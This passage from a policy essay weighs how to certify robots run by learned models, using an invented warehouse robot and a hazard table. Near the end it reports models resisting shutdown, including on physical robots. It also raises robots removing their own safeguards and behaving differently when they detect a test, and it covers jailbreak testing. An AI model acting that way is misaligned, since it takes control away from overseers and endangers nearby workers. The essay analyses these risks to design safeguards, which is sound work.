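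ISO/IEC is writing a more demanding successor, TS 22440, as a series, having cancelled a single-document version in May 2024. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes part 1, which will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled machines, and for AI that helps engineers design safety functions. Engineers will have to use it alongside existing safety standards. According to BSI, specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together, and it will include general guidance on how security threats can affect safety.

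Part 3 of TS 22440 contains worked examples, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The hydrogen paper still listed TS 22440 as a committee draft in October.

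## How could certification scope follow harm more closely?

Certification could follow harm more closely if certifiers verified physical limits on every robot and tested a learned model's decisions wherever a bad one could seriously injure someone. They would also need evidence from the places where robots work, since the same decision can be harmless in one warehouse and deadly in another. Most published proposals deal with one part of this. The proposals are largely compatible, but each costs money, and some could lead examiners to spend their time on the wrong hazards.

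### Adversarial testing before deployment

Failure-First calls on governments to require adversarial testing before robots with learned controllers work near people. This seems odd because the project attributes only 1.6% of expected harm to attacks. In another report, Failure-First warns that regulators may react to the first serious accident by demanding more adversarial testing, which it thinks would address the wrong problem.

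The project's "adversarial" tests would include both jailbreaks and ordinary instructions given in dangerous surroundings. If lawmakers wrote only "adversarial testing" into a statute, the required tests could easily cover only jailbreaks.

Makers profit from selling robots, so they have a reason to choose tests that their robots will pass. Failure-First argues that independent evaluators should set the test conditions instead. It acknowledges that compulsory testing could delay useful robots, and proposes lighter requirements for robots that work away from people.

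Failure-First has also written a voluntary standard, which no standards body has adopted. It requires testing against at least 15 families of attack with at least 20 scenarios in each, for a minimum of 300 scenarios. If each scenario took half an hour on a real robot, one round of 300 would take 150 hours. A maker that retested its model after monthly updates would need a tester working almost full time.

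Passing would still be weak evidence that a robot can resist attackers. If it resisted all 20 scenarios in a family, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 14% (0.86<sup>20</sup> is about 5%), and an attacker could use a method outside the 15 families. Grading is also unreliable. In the project's tests, two automated graders both reported a 72.4% success rate but agreed on only 32% of individual verdicts. If the verdicts were yes-or-no, the graders would have agreed on at least 45%, so some of the disagreement must be about finer distinctions, such as full or partial compliance. A certifier would have to settle those distinctions before setting a pass mark.

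### Physical limits first

Certifiers could start instead with limits on speed, force and reach that the model cannot override. These limits work whatever caused the movement, and engineers already know how to verify them. The monograph *Physical AI* (2026) describes a safety layer on the robot that allows or blocks each action the model proposes. Permission to act also expires after a set time, so a robot that loses contact with its server enters a safe state instead of repeating its last command.

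Limiting what a robot can do makes it less useful. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a robot-safety lab called Convergent Robotics, point out that handling objects requires contact, and argue that current rules push most such work behind fences. A RAND working paper quoted by The Sociable recommends favouring specialised robots. Specialised robots are easier to set limits for, but they lack the flexibility that buyers want from a VLA model.

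Limits also have to change with what the robot is holding, because a push that is harmless from a padded gripper could cut someone if the gripper held a box knife. *ANNIE* (2025), which grades robot actions by danger, treats sharing space with a person as a critical violation if the robot is using a dangerous tool, and otherwise allows it within limits on speed and acceleration.

*Open questions in physical AI safety* objects that this approach addresses the wrong kind of safety. It distinguishes action safety, such as not hitting people too hard, from decision safety, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove, and calls the collision problem solved. That is hard to accept, since injury records show that robots still crush people who are clearing jams. But the point about decisions is a good one. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the engineer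 George Pappas notes that it is fine for a robot to pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand. The two movements could be almost identical, so limits on speed and force would permit both.

### Tiers by energy and exposure

Examiners could spend more time on robots that can do more harm. Failure-First proposes four tiers of scrutiny. Surgical robots and driverless cars would face the most, followed by industrial robots that share space with workers, then warehouse robots behind barriers. Robot vacuums would face only voluntary tests. The hypothetical warehouse robot would move up a tier if its owner removed the gates that keep pickers out of its aisles.

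Some other ways of sorting robots are less helpful. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores AI agents on properties such as autonomy and reversibility, and puts driverless vehicles, surgical robots and industrial automation together in one high-risk tier, so a maker would get little credit for slowing a robot down. Rules based on a robot's shape would quickly become outdated. FAI's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* cites Proxie, which could count as a mobile robot, a cobot or even a humanoid.

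Energy and exposure are easier to measure, and tiers based on them give makers a reason to reduce both. For example, halving the warehouse robot's top speed might move it down a tier. To measure exposure, someone would have to count the people near the robot, and count again whenever the layout changed.

However, the machine's own energy is an incomplete guide to the harm it can cause. A 10 kg box that falls 1.8 metres delivers about 176 joules, more than the chassis at full speed, and a slow robot can misplace a box as easily as a fast one. A hospital robot can kill a patient by delivering the wrong medicine, which involves almost no energy. Tiers should therefore also account for the load and for how many robots one fault or intruder could affect.

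### Security work that shares the safety ratings

Robot makers could copy aircraft makers by keeping a separate security process that takes its severity ratings from the safety assessment. A certifier could then demand strong protection against the most harmful attacks without estimating how often they will happen. The maker would have to pay for two sets of specialists, and the security team's work would continue for as long as the robots were in use.

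Both teams could fail to cover some attacks. Security specialists might leave a laser or a stranger's voice to the safety engineers, who might exclude both as sabotage. A shared record of each hazard would make such gaps easier to spot. A survey also called *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a record should contain: who or what could be harmed, what triggers the hazard, which signals reveal it and how severe it could be. The record for the blinded scanner would list both sunlight and lasers as triggers, and the maker would have to make someone responsible for each. The record should also state how many robots one trigger can affect.

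### Approving the workplace as well as the product

The Oxford Martin School article *AI robots can go rogue* argues that no factory bench test can predict what a model trained on internet data will do in a kitchen, school or hospital. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* adds that a model that performs well by itself can become unsafe on particular hardware, because the load, sensor positions and delays change the effect of its output. Both points support examining the whole robot in the place where it will work.

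Failure-First proposes that an independent evaluator find a robot's weaknesses and that the robot's owner then work out which ones matter on site. A robot that mishandles sharp objects is a serious danger in a kitchen but a minor one in a plant that packs foam. A warehouse owner could count how many people walk under the high shelves.

Assessing every site would be expensive. If a maker sold to 300 warehouses and two assessors spent three days in each, the visits would take 1,800 working days, or about eight years of one person's time. Owners could assess lower-risk sites themselves, as Failure-First suggests, but an owner who has already bought the robots will not want to find a reason to stop using them.

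An even bigger difficulty is that workplaces change faster than anyone can approve them. A stack that was waist high when the assessor visited on Monday may have grown and fallen by Thursday. Assessors can check features that change slowly, such as shelf heights, floors and walking routes, and specify which changes require another visit. Stacks change too quickly for this, so the maker still needs evidence that the robot can cope with leaning ones.

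### Stating what nobody tested

A list of untested hazards is the easiest of these proposals to carry out, because examiners already know what they left out. It would help because a high score can mislead. When Failure-First used an automated evaluator on 20 scenarios in which the surroundings made an ordinary instruction dangerous, the evaluator classed 45% as benign. That is a tiny sample, but a buyer who saw only "passed 95% of tests" would not know about such a gap. Failure-First recommends telling workers about these gaps in ordinary safety meetings, since few will read a technical report.

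Makers could abuse the list by writing "not tested with dark clothing" and then blaming the owner when a robot hits a picker in black overtrousers. Regulators should therefore hold makers responsible for hazards they could have foreseen and removed, even if they disclosed them, just as designers may not rely on a warning label where a guard would work. The list could also help attackers find weaknesses, but naming a category, such as lasers, reveals far less than publishing the wavelength and timing that blind a particular scanner.

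### Compulsory incident reporting

Incident reports would help correct mistaken certificates. Failure-First asks makers to report incidents within 72 hours, including near misses and cases in which a model's text didn't match its plan. Li and colleagues also call for standardised incident reports and for testing and audit requirements that companies can realistically meet.

There could be too many reports. The warehouse fleet has four million encounters with people a year, so if one in 10,000 were a near miss, the owner would have to file more than one report a day. Software could handle the routine ones, as it does in aviation. Owners who reported honestly would also look more dangerous than careless ones unless regulators compared each fleet's reports with its hours and checked samples of its logs.

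The data would also be useful to insurers. *Open questions in physical AI safety* suggests that insurers may become the real gatekeepers, because they cannot easily price coverage for a robot with learned behavior and no claims history.

### Who would run a certification scheme?

In the most developed academic proposal, *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) want national bodies to require safety evaluations and certification before the public use of embodied AI, with auditors checking the makers. Each system would have a "model card" describing its training data, safety benchmark results, intended settings and the maker's precautions. Governments could restrict the robot to those settings by law and require it to identify itself remotely, as drones must in some countries.

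Requirements would depend on risk, so a child's toy would face different tests from a driverless limousine. Perlo and colleagues, citing *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), say that risk depends on a robot's abilities and where it works. They leave the categories and pass marks to technical experts. That is understandable in a policy paper, but those decisions determine most of the scope. A card full of benchmark scores could also look thorough but leave a buyer unable to judge the danger.

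Perlo and colleagues propose that governments have either a national testing laboratory inside an AI safety institute or private organisations run the scheme. They think existing consumer-safety laboratories, which test things like materials and locks, could not realistically do the job. A stricter option would allow only robots with quantitative proof of safety. The paper says outside bodies test machines under the EU's Machinery Regulation, but makers can assess most machines themselves. Compulsory certification would therefore change European practice more than the paper implies.

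Failure-First proposes that AI safety institutes write the tests and accredit private evaluators, and that workplace regulators enforce the results. Evaluators could not employ anyone who had worked for the company under examination in the previous three years, and the accrediting institute would set their fees. A small coordinating body would handle newly discovered attacks, with publication after 90 days in most cases and after 12 months for flaws in a model's basic design.

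This division seems better than giving everything to a new laboratory. Workplace inspectors can already enter a warehouse and penalise its owner. AI institutes know how to test models but, according to Failure-First, have no programme for testing robots. The project concedes that coordinating so many organisations would be hard. Twelve months is a long time to leave a known danger in an aisle, so owners would need temporary restrictions.

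### Can a robot be capable, certifiably safe and open to scrutiny?

Failure-First argues that a robot working near people can have any two of capability, certifiable safety and transparency, but not all three. It defines capability as reliably following instructions and doing useful work. Certifiable safety means that an evaluator can verify that the robot will not cause physical harm. Transparency means that the public knows the test methods, the attacks covered and the remaining risks.

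The argument has three premises. First, a robot's ability to follow instructions makes it both useful and dangerous, because an instruction that is safe in one place can be harmful in another. Second, evaluators who examine text tend to miss the most harmful cases, because the danger comes from the robot's surroundings. Third, publishing those cases helps attackers more than defenders, who do not yet have a way to prevent them.

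Failure-First then considers what would be possible if a regulator gave up transparency, certification or full capability. Without transparency, an evaluator could certify a capable robot for a confidential set of conditions. Without certification, a maker could sell the robot and publish its known dangers. Without full capability, the robot could be limited to instructions that are safe everywhere. To keep all three, the evaluator would have to predict the result of any instruction in any surroundings, which it cannot do with a finite set of tests. Publishing the tests would also show attackers what the evaluator had not tested.

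Certifiers ask whether a machine's risk is tolerable under stated conditions. The argument is right that nobody can test every instruction everywhere, but certifiers don't do that for any machine, and even an ordinary tool such as a bread knife would fail such a test.

Suppose the warehouse robot's certificate covers only its physical limits: a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, a maximum arm force and a ban on opening the gripper above 1.8 metres. An examiner can verify all of these without considering the robot's instructions. Staff can still tell the robot to do anything within those limits. The maker can also publish the limits, because knowing the top speed does not help an attacker raise it. For the hazards that these limits control, the robot can have all three properties.

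Failure-First partly concedes this, accepting that barriers, speed limits and restricted conditions may make the problem manageable. It also describes its argument as structural, not a formal proof. It does not show why the conditions would have to be confidential. Secrecy would be self-defeating in a warehouse, because staff would not know to keep children out of the aisles unless someone told them that the approval excludes children.

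The project also compares its argument with Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which shows that no single procedure can decide questions about the behaviour of every possible program. Engineers can still build a particular program, such as a braking controller, in a way that lets them prove what it does.

The limits do not help with the leaning stack. In that case, an examiner can only estimate how often the robot chooses badly under particular conditions, and the estimate becomes less reliable as the range of tasks grows. Openness is less of a problem than the argument suggests, because examiners can publish the types of test and the scores while keeping the individual scenes secret. Under the project's own standard, at least 20% of the scenarios in each round should be new.

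Failure-First concludes that regulators should certify a company's risk management instead of the product's safety, and cites aviation as a model. But aviation regulators certify both, and a robot maker with excellent procedures could still sell an arm that breaks fingers. The aviation example is therefore a reason to add checks on the company while keeping the checks on the machine.

### Privacy and emotional dependence

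Two groups of researchers want robot safety to cover much more than collisions. PAISI's *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, by Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking, includes privacy, emotional dependence and misaligned goals among the risks. Alt and colleagues agree, but they go too far in saying that existing standards cover only immediate harm on impact, since makers already have a general duty to prevent falling objects. Their example of a robot handing a knife to a toddler does show that a gentle, well-controlled movement can lead to injury. Both groups are setting up organisations to work on these problems, so they have an interest in showing that the field is neglected.

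The case for including privacy in certification is stronger. Häon and Stocking describe a home robot as a moving camera and microphone with access to the floor plan and the owner's schedule. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude, while steering a robot, photographed confidential material at a user's request. AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* counts at least 15 state privacy frameworks in the United States, none designed for continuous recording, 3D maps of homes or guests who never consented.

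Safety certification can cover access to a robot's camera and leave consent and storage to data-protection authorities. Those authorities already decide what companies may collect and how long they may keep it, and the argument for leaving all of privacy to them is that a specialist in physical safety has nothing to add. But a tester who is checking whether an intruder can control the motors can also check access to the camera for little extra money. For a robot vacuum, which can violate a family's privacy more easily than it can injure them, the camera check might be the most valuable part of the examination.

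It is harder to certify that a robot won't cause emotional dependence. Häon and Stocking worry especially about children, and Perlo and colleagues expect a physical presence to strengthen the attachments people already form with chatbots. Such harm might take months to develop and would vary from person to person, and examiners have no accepted threshold for it. Certification can leave it out for warehouse robots, and consumer law and long-term studies generally seem more suitable than a test before sale. The exception is a robot sold for companionship, whose maker should have evidence that the product does more good than harm.

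### A robot with aims nobody gave it

Häon and Stocking also worry that a robot's model might pursue harmful goals of its own. They cite a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini chatbot told a man to stage a "catastrophic accident" at a storage site at Miami airport. He waited for a truck, but it never came, and he went home. A robot would not have needed a person to act for it. They acknowledge that the alleged behaviour developed over a long conversation, and say they know of no evidence that current language models pursue such a goal without that kind of conversation.

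There is more evidence of models that carry on with a task when they should stop. *Open questions in physical AI safety* reports that models from several companies have resisted shutdown, including on physical robots and after being told to allow it. The paper attributes this to training that rewards finishing tasks. A warehouse robot with that tendency could hurt someone even if it had no hostile plan.

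Separate brakes protect people whatever the model's reason for driving at them, but two requirements would be specific to this risk.

Alt and colleagues warn that a robot with physical access to its own hardware might remove its safeguards. For the warehouse robot, an engineer can measure whether the arm reaches its own scanner or another robot's emergency stop. The maker can also deny the model permission to change the safety limits. Failure-First calls for a hardware emergency stop that works independently of the AI software, which would also help against intruders.

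Alt and colleagues expect advanced robot models to recognise simulations and behave differently in them. Examiners should therefore compare test results with the robot's behaviour during a random sample of ordinary shifts. The same essay raises wider worries, such as robots that build more robots or make coups easier. These belong in other laws because they do not depend on any defect that an examiner could find in one warehouse robot.

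### A scope for the warehouse robot

The table applies these ideas to the invented robot. The approval would cover trained adult staff, dry level floors, boxes up to 10 kg and shelves up to 1.8 metres high. An outside examiner would be involved wherever one event could kill or one cause could affect many robots, and the maker would be allowed to assess the rest.

| Hazard | Cause | Severity | Exposure | Evidence required | Responsible party |
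|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot does not brake for a picker | Worn-out part | Broken bone | Four million encounters a year across the fleet | Failure rates of parts, stopping tests | Maker |
| Scanner does not detect a picker | Dark clothing, sunlight or a laser | Broken bone | Anyone in an aisle, with the same blind spot on all 500 robots | Tests with dark fabrics, bright light and lasers | Maker, with outside examiner |
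| Arm traps a hand | Picker reaches for the same shelf | Cut or broken fingers | Whenever people and robots share shelves | Force measurements with each gripper | Maker, or integrator if it changes the gripper |
| Box falls on someone | Model uses a leaning stack or shelf edge | Possibly fatal | 60 million boxes a year | Tests with unstable stacks, checks of boxes in real aisles | Maker and outside examiner; owner counts people below |
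| Robot restarts while someone clears a jam | Automatic restart | Possibly fatal | Every jam and repair | Restart button away from the danger, trials with staff | Maker, with outside examiner; owner enforces lockout |
| Robot obeys a dangerous order | Hurried worker or hostile stranger | Possibly fatal | Anyone near a robot that accepts speech | Attempts to talk the robot past its limits | Maker, with outside examiner |
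| Intruder controls the fleet | Stolen or shared password | Many injuries at once | All 500 robots | Count of robots that one password controls | Maker for the server, owner for staff accounts, outside tester |
| Update makes a hazard worse | Retrained model | Up to many deaths | All 500 robots | Tests agreed in advance, then a week on ten robots | Maker; outside examiner approves the plan |

The row about falling boxes differs most from European law, because an outside examiner would assess the model that chooses where boxes go. In the invented figures used earlier, badly placed boxes injure 12 people a year and failed brakes injure 0.2, so an examiner with limited time should spend most of it on box placement.

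Naming a responsible party also matters for compensation. Failure-First points out that a robot that correctly carries out a harmful instruction may have no defect in the usual legal sense, and it is uncertain whether courts would treat its inability to reason about its surroundings as a defect. If the certificate makes the maker responsible for testing unstable stacks, an injured picker at least knows to ask the maker for evidence.

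The certificate would also list untested conditions, such as wet floors, the presence of children and instructions in languages other than English. If the owner held an open day, the robots would stay parked because children might attend.
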